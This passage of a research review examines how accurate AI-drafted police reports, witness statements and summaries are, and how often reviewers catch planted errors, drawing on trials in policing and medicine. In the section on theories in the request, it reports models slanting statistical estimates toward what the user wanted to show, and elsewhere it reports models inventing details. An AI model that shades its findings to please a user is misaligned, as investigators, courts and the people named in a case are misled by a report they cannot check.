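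A stricter audit found many more errors in much shorter material. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, summarise 192 written conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The conversations had 4 to 20 turns each, and the summaries had two to nine sentences. Pairs of trained annotators looked for ten types of error.

The annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of summaries. The definition of hallucination was broad. It included words attributed to the wrong speaker, events in the wrong order, details linked to the wrong thing and changes of meaning, all of which this report calls distortions. It also included added explanations, such as a guess at why somebody asked a question. At least one whole turn of the conversation was missing from 29.7% of the summaries. The figure rose to 73.4% when the annotators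 counted any missing detail as an omission, but any summary has to leave out some details.

The 70.3% is a share of summaries, while CJR's figure of under 1% is a share of facts. Even at CJR's rate, about a third of 40-claim statements would contain at least one error. Most types of error in the Llama summaries appeared in only one sentence of an affected summary, so the other sentences could be correct.

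Ramnath and colleagues also recorded where the errors were. Additions with no basis in the conversation came mostly at the end of a summary, while statements credited to the wrong speaker and changed meanings came mostly in the middle. Summaries most often left out turns from the middle of the conversation. If the pattern holds for interviews, a supervisor with ten minutes might do well to check the last sentences of the draft and play the middle of the recording. However, the study used short typed chats and does not show that the same positions are risky in an hour of speech.

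In 20.8% of the study's summaries, the model stated a speaker's claim as fact, an error especially relevant to police work. When the employee in the warehouse interview says she locked up at nine, "The witness says she locked up at nine" is an accurate summary, but "The warehouse was locked from nine" is an unsupported inference, since she might be mistaken or lying. A reviewer comparing the second version with the interview could easily approve it because the wording is so close to hers. Ramnath and colleagues consider this error acceptable in casual summaries but a problem where the stakes are high.

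*Beyond Passing Tests* provides some evidence on how a current model handles longer documents. Claude Opus 5.5 also read the full text of the selected papers and recorded each one's findings in a table. The second coder independently filled in 139 rows from 124 papers and agreed with the model on 85.6% of the entries. They agreed less often, 79.1% of the time, on the direction of an effect, meaning whether a technique had made things better or worse. Some of these disagreements will have been the person's mistakes, so the model's error rate could be well below 20%. Still, a wrong direction is a serious distortion, comparable to an investigative summary that lists a phone record as contradicting an alibi when the record supports it.

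The best-known error rate for legal AI, 33% for retrieval-based research tools, comes from a 2024 Stanford test. It predates all of these results, and quoting it as a rate for current tools would be a mistake. The newer legal audits described above don't provide a replacement, because they measured whether a tool sorted documents correctly. As Cameron points out, Redgrave tested no summaries, chronologies or case narratives, although lawyers can produce all of these with the same software. Auditors can count sorting errors because each document is either relevant or not, at least by one expert's judgment. Chronologies have no agreed answer key, since two good ones for the same case may differ in many places.

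### Comparing models with people

A model's error rate alone can't settle whether a police force should use it, because the force's own staff also invent and omit things. The proper comparison is between two complete processes: an officer going through the record and writing the summary alone, and a model drafting the summary for an officer to review. Two medical studies made part of this comparison by testing unreviewed model summaries against those written by clinicians.

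*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) used 70 invented patient records, each covering ten visits to a family doctor. GPT-4 and a doctor each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both summaries with access to the record. The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher overall (7.39 out of 10, against 7.00 for the model's). The raters identified 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in the model's. The model was less likely to omit important information but included much more unnecessary information.

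The raters labelled one of the model's errors a hallucination. The summary correctly reported a higher dose but gave "worsening control" of diabetes as the reason, when the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well. The error is similar to the one in the police report, which wrongly stated that a victim who was not taken to hospital had refused to go. Clinicians and investigators both read summaries to learn why something happened, so this type of error is likely to matter to both.

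The raters were not supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so any preference for or against AI could have affected the scores. The seven doctors who took part also co-authored the study and wrote both the records and the summaries.

*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared one-sentence summaries by GPT-4o with those that emergency doctors had written in 99 real cases. Reviewing doctors rated the model's summaries higher on accuracy (4.18 out of 5 against 3.40), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). They preferred the model's summary in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, with 11 ties, but that difference could be due to chance.

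The accuracy result may be biased toward the model because reviewers judged both summaries against notes from an earlier hospital stay, which the model had also worked from. The original doctors had met the patient, so a doctor who correctly wrote down something the patient had just said could lose points because it wasn't in those notes. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 cases in which the two summaries gave different reasons for the visit, but smaller differences of this kind could remain. A police audit that compared officers' reports with body-camera footage would have the same problem with anything the officer saw off camera.

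The model also needed help to reach this level. In early trials, it treated past events as part of the current visit. Before running the comparison, the researchers added three similar cases to each prompt, along with the doctors' summaries of them. An investigator who pastes a file into a general-purpose assistant will not have added such examples, and confusing an old incident with a new one would be a serious error in a criminal case.

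Human reviewers can perform worse than models. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared models with lawyers and billing specialists at checking law firms' invoices line by line. The best models scored 81% on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the best group of people scored 43%. Invoice checking is repetitive and has explicit rules, so it is more like matching payments to a ledger than judging whether a witness was sober.

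A model that summarizes records as accurately as people do may still not provide everything an investigation needs. The doctors in the study by Shemtob and colleagues spent a median of seven minutes reading each record before they wrote, while GPT-4 produced a summary in 16 seconds. But a person who has read the record can answer questions about it, and may notice later that a new statement contradicts it. An officer who only approves a model's draft saves the reading time but loses this knowledge. Neither medical study measured that loss, because the raters scored only the text.

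### When the request contains a theory

The auditors so far asked neutral questions, but investigators often have a theory and may put it in the prompt. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested how this affects a model's conclusions. They created five years of price data for 50 imaginary hospitals, including 18 affected by a merger. They built in price rises of 7% to 10% in three departments and none in three others. They then gave the same data to 14 models with three requests. In the first, the user asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they do not.

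The models could write and run their own statistical analysis, and each ran every request 30 times, or 15 times for Google's models. With the neutral request, newer models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were generally the most accurate, but they were also among the most easily influenced by what the user wanted. When the user wanted to show no price rise, these models' estimates fell sharply towards zero, although the data had not changed. The same happened when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops.

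Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful model given a prompt with "I want to show" could present its findings sympathetically without changing them. This answers the possible objection that the phrase is an instruction to argue a case, and that the models followed it. Their answer is convincing where the reader sees only the conclusion, because a prosecutor who receives a summary without the prompt cannot know that the model wrote it to support one side.

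If the warehouse investigator suspects Gary and asks for evidence that he helped the thieves, the model could quote his message about lending the keys and leave out another in which he angrily asks for them back. A reviewer who checked every claim in the draft against the source record would find nothing wrong, even though the wording of the request had caused the omission. Asking "Who had Gary's keys that night?" would keep the investigator's theory out of the prompt. The investigator could also ask for evidence that Gary was not involved and compare the two answers.

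Allen and Peterson didn't test this application. Their models estimated an effect from a table of numbers, which is a different task from selecting messages from a file. They also didn't test a less obvious source of bias, such as an officer's notes in the file that name Gary as the suspect even though the question is neutral. Their result still weakens the assumption that buying a more capable model solves the problem, since models that were more accurate on neutral questions were often more likely to follow the user's wishes.

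### From accurate answers to good decisions

Models that score well on simple questions may not do as well on realistic work. Palmieri and colleagues contrast two cybersecurity tests in their July 2026 survey of research on open-source intelligence. In one, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of 72% for human experts. In the other, models had to sort through incoming material, search for more and write a report, as threat analysts do. No model described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept.

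Palmieri and colleagues also found that researchers had tested AI agents, which choose and run their own searches, only in benign conditions. Suspects can post false information for an agent to find, and the agent's accuracy on honest material would be a poor guide to how well it handles such deception. Palmieri and colleagues worked from a curated collection of studies, so they may have missed some.

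Within that collection, researchers had neglected decision support as well as verification. The audits in this section don't fill the gap in decision support, because they scored documents, facts and written summaries rather than decisions. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers could take a closed case with a known outcome, give some investigators a model's summary and others the full file, and compare which leads each group pursued and dropped.

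## Police trials, blind ratings and interviews

Audits score text that no reviewer has corrected. Police forces have also tried drafting tools on duty, with officers who had to review each draft before signing it. Researchers studying these trials timed the officers, asked for their opinions or had supervisors rate the finished reports. None reported comparing the signed reports with the footage claim by claim, so the results are much better evidence of how long review takes and how people feel about it than of how many errors it catches.

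### How Draft One turns audio into a report

The best-studied tool is Draft One, which the body-camera maker Axon announced in April 2024. It uses speech-recognition software to transcribe the camera's audio, then sends the transcript to a language model with written instructions on what a report should contain. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The drafts typically gave the date, time and officer's name, then the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted and the grounds for suspicion.

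The officer first enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, a paper written mostly by Axon staff, say that the draft is based only on the transcript, not on these details. Adams and colleagues describe a draft based on both. The two accounts may concern different versions, but the difference matters because a model given the intended charge could slant its account towards it, much as Allen and Peterson's models slanted their estimates towards what the user wanted to show.

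When the transcript lacks a fact the model needs, the model writes an INSERT statement, and the officer must edit every one before continuing. Agencies can also require officers to write a minimum share of the text themselves. In Warren, Michigan, the minimum is 10%, according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. Some drafts contain deliberately absurd sentences for the officer to delete. Finally, according to the EFF, a US digital-rights group, the officer signs a statement that the report is consistent with their recollection. An officer can sign this without replaying any footage.

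The INSERT statements help only with gaps the model can detect. Suppose the first officer at the warehouse sees that the lock on the loading door is undamaged but doesn't mention it aloud. The lock won't be in the transcript, so nothing will prompt the model to leave a space for it, even though an undamaged lock would make Gary's keys important. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast from the US research institute RTI International, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn gives the further examples of a person who sweats, looks around or seems nervous. Officers often record such signs to explain why they doubted what someone told them.

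One remedy is for officers to talk more. Before the trial by Adams and colleagues, officers learned to describe their actions and observations aloud and to record a spoken summary on camera, because earlier testing had shown that this made drafts more accurate and detailed. An officer can easily do this after a burglary call but would struggle to do it during a chase.

*Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) transcribed body-camera footage with Whisper and found that it did well on routine traffic stops but repeated phrases or missed key details in noisy, chaotic scenes. When two versions of Whisper transcribed the same footage, about a third of the words in one transcript were missing from the other. Some of those extra words may have been wrong, so the figure measures only how much the transcripts disagreed.

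Audio can also preserve things an officer has forgotten. A sergeant in Oklahoma City told Fortune (2024) that his draft included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which he didn't remember hearing. He called the report "100% accurate", but he would have needed the recording to confirm the colour.

### The Manchester trial

In May 2024, Adams and colleagues began a randomised trial with the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video that repeatedly stressed checking the draft and removing anything that wasn't factual. The two groups filed 755 reports. The researchers measured how long officers took from opening each new report to submitting it to a supervisor. They had registered this method in advance, so they couldn't choose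 the most striking analysis afterwards.

Draft One made no statistically significant difference to how long officers took to complete reports. The main analysis estimated a saving of 30 minutes per report, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a saving of 107 minutes to a loss of 48. Completion times varied much more than the researchers had planned for, with a standard deviation of about 519 minutes instead of the 47 they had used to choose their sample size. Some reports probably stayed open while officers answered other calls or went off shift.

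Two further analyses, which the researchers had not registered, limit the influence of these extreme times and are more informative.

| Analysis | Estimated effect of Draft One | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, in minutes | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All reports, on a logarithmic scale | 2% faster | 20% faster to 20% slower |
| Without the longest 5% of reports | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |

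The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant change. Axon had advertised a saving of 82%, and the last two rows rule out anything close to that for the whole report. A saving of a few minutes is still possible.

Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, so a draft saved them little typing. They also had to enter separate data for every person they spoke to and every item they collected, which Draft One did not do. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who co-wrote the study, says in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* that the time officers spent verifying and correcting the drafts was a third reason. If he is right, checking a draft in Manchester took about as long as writing one.

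The Manchester result is compatible with both careful review and almost no review, because time stamps show only how long each officer took to submit a report. An officer who checked every sentence could have taken as long as one who skimmed the draft and then spent half an hour entering names.

Adams also warned against giving the result too much weight, telling the public broadcaster KQED that the trial covered "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might need fewer corrections. But officers would still have to do the data entry, and those with good templates would still have little typing to save.

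### Why officers believed they had saved time

After the trial, *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Manchester's patrol officers and supervisors. Among officers who had used Draft One, 48% said it had saved them time. Users and non-users were both generally favourable, and their ratings of the tool's usefulness, speed and effect on quality did not differ significantly, so using it apparently did little to change what officers expected of it.

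On the RTI podcast, Adams said the officers' belief was "empirically not true" and attributed it to confirmation bias. The trial doesn't quite show that, because the average effect would also be zero if half the officers saved five minutes and the other half lost five. Warren's police commissioner described a similar split to WXYZ about three weeks into a 60-day pilot, with skilled writers gaining little and weaker writers gaining a lot. To tell whether the Manchester officers were mistaken, researchers would have to compare each officer's answer with that officer's own times before and during the trial.

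Barter has another explanation. "It's a lot less thinking to do," he told Proof News, and he believes this feels like saving time. For review, this possibility is more worrying than simple over-optimism, because officers who don't have to put events in order themselves may not notice when something doesn't fit.

Manchester decided not to buy the tool. According to Adams, Axon quoted over $500,000 for its full package, or 23% of what the department had left after paying its staff. Draft One alone would have taken about 11%. Anchorage, Alaska, also dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. Its deputy chief said, according to the EFF, that reviewing the drafts used up time saved by generating them. Officers also had to add what the audio had missed, "if they saw something but didn't say it". Anchorage reached the same conclusion as Manchester, though not from a randomised trial.

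Axon disputes this. A spokesperson told Proof News that the company's figures reflect the experience of many agencies and that Draft One saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That average of 22 minutes per report is almost the same as the one Kulkarni and colleagues give, 21.93 minutes or about 42% of the usual writing time, which is based on what officers claimed in surveys. If Axon's total rests on similar claims, the larger number of reports doesn't make it more reliable, because thousands of officers could share the same mistaken impression.

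Kulkarni and colleagues also mention that 326 police agencies were piloting the system. Such counts are weak evidence of usefulness, since departments often get AI features as part of a larger contract. Police in Kennewick, Washington, who had not yet switched on their AI features, told Proof News that their new contract for cameras and Tasers would have cost about the same without AI.

### Supervisors and experts rate the finished reports

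A tool that saves no time could still be worth having if it produced better reports. Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts, chosen for their background in equity and inclusion in law enforcement, rate 113 pairs of reports, scoring each report out of 5. Officers had written one report in each pair with Draft One and the other without it. Neither the experts nor the people running the study knew which was which.

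| Quality | Without Draft One | With Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology and coherence were statistically significant. Better coherence helps a prosecutor who has to understand an incident quickly. However, the experts had no scale for rating accuracy, and a report can be coherent and use the correct terms but still identify the wrong man. Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) also reports no significant difference between races in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words. This is somewhat reassuring, although it doesn't prove that no difference exists.

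Adams and his co-authors did ask about accuracy in a 2026 experiment. They recruited 92 law-enforcement reviewers, all sergeants or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The reviewers made 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had written 20 of those reports with Draft One. The study was triple-blind, so the reviewers did not know which reports involved AI.

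The reviewers were no better than chance at guessing which reports were AI-assisted. Police1, a news site for officers, has advised that recognising AI-written reports is now a core part of a supervisor's job. If these very experienced reviewers can't recognise them, a department that wants to know which reports involved AI will have to record that when the officer writes them.

Overall quality ratings did not differ reliably between the two kinds of report, but reviewers rated the AI-assisted ones lower on accuracy (p = 0.038; if there were no real effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time). In a summary published by the ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, Adams estimates that AI assistance lowered a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th on "perceived accuracy".

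This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers tested six qualities, including accuracy, and with six tests the chance of at least one false alarm is higher than 4%. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.008. All six estimates were lower for AI-assisted reports, which the researchers count as further evidence (p = 0.031), but that calculation treats the six as independent. A reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once, so all six estimates are more likely to be lower by chance than if they were independent. All of the AI results also rest on just 20 reports.

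The reviewers most likely judged how accurate each report seemed, without checking it against the footage. The ACLU's account describes them judging 80 reports and mentions no recordings, and Adams uses the phrase "perceived accuracy". A reviewer with only the text can't notice that a witness said "blue" where the report has "black", and might give a low score to a true but clumsy account. Something in the AI-assisted reports made experienced supervisors trust them less, but the lower ratings don't show that these reports contained more errors or that the supervisors had found any.

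The AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read, but this does not seem to explain the reviewers' ratings, which did not vary with measured complexity. Missing visual detail may explain them, since reviewers also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete in an area where a tool that works only from a transcript is bound to leave gaps.

Despite the lower accuracy ratings, the reviewers approved both kinds of report at the same rate, about 22%. Adams and his co-authors regard this as a failure of oversight, because supervisors sensed a problem and approved the reports anyway. But the reviewers turned down nearly four in five reports of each kind, so they were not approving them automatically. The sample is also too small to show that the approval rates are equal. If the ratings were spread evenly, the AI-assisted reports received about 88 ratings, and a real difference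 of ten percentage points in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

The ACLU, which opposes AI-written police reports, takes a more favorable view of supervisors, concluding that polished text does not fool experienced managers. The accuracy ratings give this some support, but the approval decisions don't. A supervisor's doubts protect nobody unless they make the supervisor less likely to approve the report.

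Supervisors who knew about the AI were more positive. In the survey by Boehme and colleagues, Manchester's supervisors reported noticeable improvements in the quality and completeness of reports. The undersheriff of Kent County, Michigan, where deputies use AI only for non-violent offences, told WXYZ that prosecutors like the AI reports because they are typically more thorough. Unlike the blind reviewers, these people see reports in their real work, but their opinions may also reflect what they expect from a new tool, an influence that blind rating removes. A prosecutor can see that a report is more detailed, but needs the footage to check whether the details are right.

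### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire's ADA, the tool that invented a description of a woman, gave the witness as well as the officer a chance to check the draft. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) studied its use in non-urgent domestic-abuse cases, where officers interview victims by video link. ADA transcribed the interview and produced a witness statement two or three minutes after it had a complete recording. It also wrote a risk assessment and a handover summary, and displayed some of the sources of risk and elements of the offence it had identified. The officer checked the statement, and the officer and the witness had to agree on a final version before the witness signed it.

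A witness can catch errors that a supervisor could not. The warehouse employee, for example, would know that she never saw a driver. But a person who has just described being abused may not want to argue about wording with a police officer, and may sign a fluent statement that is only roughly right. The pilot did not measure how often witnesses made corrections.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird interviewed users and other stakeholders, analysed the language of the statements and examined data on how long the work took. They found few spelling or grammar mistakes, but the statements set out the context and story of an incident poorly and contained small omissions and errors, including some details the model had invented. Most were academic in style and used words that witnesses don't normally use, although a witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words. Officers who struggled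 with writing found ADA helpful, as in Warren, while experienced officers wrote better statements without it. Neither pilot established whether the officers who gain most from a draft are also the least able to see what is wrong with it.

Measures of language can't show how well officers checked the statements, because the invented description would pass any grammar check and score well for readability. Calder and colleagues also point out that the AI and human statements came from different interviews. If the AI happened to receive the more confused or distressing interviews, its statements would look worse for reasons unrelated to the tool. Having an officer and the model each write a statement from the same recording would remove this problem.

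The pilot did not save time overall. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird conclude that the need for extra quality checks offset some of the gains, and Adams, in the ACLU's summary, cites an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident from their evaluation. The extra time could have helped accuracy if officers spent it comparing the statement with the recording, but not if they spent it rewriting academic prose. The evaluation covered only the first version of ADA, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected the second version, which had already been built, to do better.

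### What officers can report about their own checking

Researchers can interview officers to find out which parts of a draft they say they check, which parts they skip and what gets in the way. Interviews can't provide a detection rate, because officers can't report errors they never noticed. Officers may also describe the checking they know they should do rather than the checking they actually do. An interviewer could test this by asking an officer to review a draft on the spot and recording which passages of footage the officer opens.

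Officers may also check less carefully after a trial ends. Quinn has seen officers pay close attention to a new tool's output at first and then grow comfortable with it. This is one person's experience, but it fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a careful reviewer of a fairly accurate model finds no errors most of the time. Anchorage's trial lasted three months, and Warren planned a 60-day trial. If Quinn is right, short pilots measure review when officers are most careful, and departments that rely on them will expect too much of review a year later. Mustafa and Husain also cite a system for analysing body-camera audio that two US departments used routinely without assessing its accuracy.

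Adams also worries about memory. On the RTI podcast, he argued that officers think through an incident by writing about it, and that an officer who only reviews a draft will remember less when the case reaches court a year later. He would have officers start with their own notes or a spoken account, have the model organize it, and then edit every sentence. The notes or account would give the reviewer something independent to compare the draft with. Nobody has tested this approach against Draft One's, and Adams said he knew of no evaluation of tools that ask officers about missing details.

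Truleo, another drafting tool, already starts from a spoken account. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird describe an officer leaving a voicemail, which the software turns into a report for a final check. The officer can mention the undamaged lock when dictating, so this design avoids Draft One's main weakness. But it also makes the officer's memory the source record, so comparing the draft with the dictation won't reveal mistakes the officer made while dictating.

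*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) states that AI report-writing tools can introduce errors even when officers review the drafts. To measure how often officers miss such errors, researchers need the footage, the original draft and the signed report for each incident. Without the draft, they can count the errors that remain in the signed report but not the ones the officer caught. In the version of Draft One that the EFF describes, the draft disappears when the officer closes the window, so researchers cannot calculate a detection rate from ordinary use.

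## Experiments with errors planted in AI drafts

To calculate a detection rate, researchers have to know every error in a draft before the reviewer sees it, and the simplest way is to plant the errors themselves. Suppose an experimenter takes an accurate draft of the warehouse employee's statement, adds "The driver was a man of about thirty" and changes Gary's keys to hers. After an officer reviews and signs the statement, the experimenter checks those two places. If one error is gone, the officer caught half of them. Nobody has to search the signed statement for unknown errors or argue about what counts as one.

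A fair test also counts the correct claims that the officer changed, because an officer who deleted everything even slightly doubtful would catch every error but leave a useless statement.

These experiments usually score an error as caught only if the final version is right. The reviewer has to check the claim, recognise the error and correct it, so the score is closer to c × d in the earlier formula than to the detection rate alone. An officer who never played the recording gets the same score as one who played it and misheard, although they need different help.

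Experiments with planted errors can't show how often models make errors, because the experimenter chooses how many to plant. The results also depend on which errors the experimenter chooses. A driver invented by a researcher may be easier or harder to spot than one invented by a model.

### Physicians reviewing replies to patients

The experiment most like the review of a police draft comes from primary care, where language models can draft doctors' replies to messages patients send through a clinic's website. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, including wrong facts and harmful omissions. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits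 removed the errors.

According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, a summary of the study for clinicians, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients, and only one physician fixed all four. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, so one unusually obscure mistake does not explain the result.

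Together the physicians had 80 chances to fix a faulty draft and did so about 27 times. If those chances were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share they caught would run from about 24% to 44%. A different set of four errors could have produced a figure outside that range. At a catch rate of one third, a reviewer of the 40-claim warehouse statement would miss about 1.3 of the 2.0 errors expected in it.

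Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Nearly all of them had let at least one faulty draft through, but a physician who misses an error has no reason to lower their opinion of the draft.

Clinicians seem more selective in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Two thirds is therefore a poor estimate of the share of errors that reach real patients. But frequent editing is only weak evidence of checking, because a doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone without noticing that the dose is wrong.

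### How much clinicians say they check

Biro's physicians may have missed errors because they didn't check or because they checked and saw nothing wrong. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, provide some evidence on how often health professionals check. They surveyed 126 at a large Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI at least weekly to write clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries. These regular users reported checking an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record.

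This figure is self-reported, so the true one may be lower. "Line by line" is also ambiguous, since a doctor can read every line of a discharge summary without opening the patient's chart. Taken at face value, the figure means three in ten documents get less than a full check. If reviewers skipped three in ten warehouse statements entirely and caught 80% of the errors in the rest, the average statement would still contain about 0.9 errors, more than twice as many as if they had checked every statement.

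Almost three quarters of the regular users worried about factual errors, and 64.3% had come across an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety if it had stayed in the record. The rest may not have encountered such an error, or may have missed it.

Users who trusted the tools more verified a smaller share of the output (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may make people check less, or people who check less may find fewer errors and so keep trusting the tools. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate these explanations, and the two effects may well reinforce each other. A supervisor who skips the recording finds no errors, concludes that the tool is good and skips the next recording more readily.

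### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

In other experiments, doctors received a model's advice on a case instead of a draft to edit. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference material. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

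Physicians with the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, the whole loss came from the other three, where physicians given wrong advice still chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time. They seem to have resisted wrong advice much better than Biro's physicians caught wrong drafts. One likely reason is that they had to make their own diagnosis, with about 12 minutes per case, while a reviewer can simply send a draft.

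The trial had no group without advice, so some of the 14-point difference may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. Physicians who ignored the altered recommendations might also have scored below 84.9%. An earlier experiment with 223 health professionals partly addresses this problem because it measured their unaided accuracy. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, their review of AI in medical education, that wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

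All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The training did not fully protect them from the model's errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial had no untrained group, so nobody can tell how much the training helped. Officers in the Manchester trial of Draft One were trained with a 17-minute video.

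People may treat a model's wrong advice much as they treat a colleague's. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A supervisor might be as likely to accept the description of the driver as "of about thirty" from a trusted detective as from a model. However, the model can write many more statements, and it has no first-hand knowledge of the interview.

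Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. An investigator with a firm theory about Gary could make that second mistake and delete a correct claim that clears him.

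### When an aid misses something

Psychologists studied over-reliance on machines long before language models. In 1999 Skitka and colleagues had people respond to events shown on their instruments in a simulated flight task. People without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events. People with an aid that usually flagged events responded to only 59% of those it failed to flag. The events were easy to see, but people with the aid were no longer looking as hard. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information".

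A small eye-tracking study found a similar effect in medicine. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, according to Sánchez. The drop is more convincing than a sample of ten might suggest because each reader was tested under both conditions, although the researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors.

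Both results concern omissions, the hardest kind of error to find in an investigative summary. The radiologists had the whole image in front of them and still overlooked cancers when no prompt appeared. A supervisor who reads a summary that leaves out the wine doesn't have the interview on the same page. Supervisors probably won't notice more omissions than the radiologists did unless they routinely go through the recording before reading the draft.

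In another mammography experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, the errors were wrong suggestions rather than missing ones. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer and saw a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

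| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but the three groups performed almost identically when it was right. Similarly, if a police force tested its reviewers only on accurate drafts, its most and least careful supervisors would get nearly the same score. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often radiologists go wrong at work because, as Sánchez notes, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and the readings had no consequences for any patient.

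People may also catch more errors in practice than these figures suggest. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity, in which software had wrongly diagnosed an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases. That figure may be low partly because clinicians can usually see the tracing and the software's reading together, which makes them easy to compare. Accepting the wrong diagnosis still led to unnecessary drugs for one patient in ten.

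Experiments with planted errors measure how people behave when a machine is wrong, but they don't measure whether the machine does more harm than good. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. Readers found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Readers using AI can miss more of the cancers that it overlooks and still find more cancers in total. Similarly, a search tool for an 800-hour footage collection could help investigators find more relevant frames overall, but they would still want to know which frames they had stopped looking for.

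### Fabrications left in finished legal work

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), first released in March 2025, reports a trial that counted the errors remaining in finished legal work. In the trial, 127 law students completed six realistic assignments, such as analysing a complaint or drafting a persuasive letter. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool. The researchers randomly assigned which tasks each student did under each condition.

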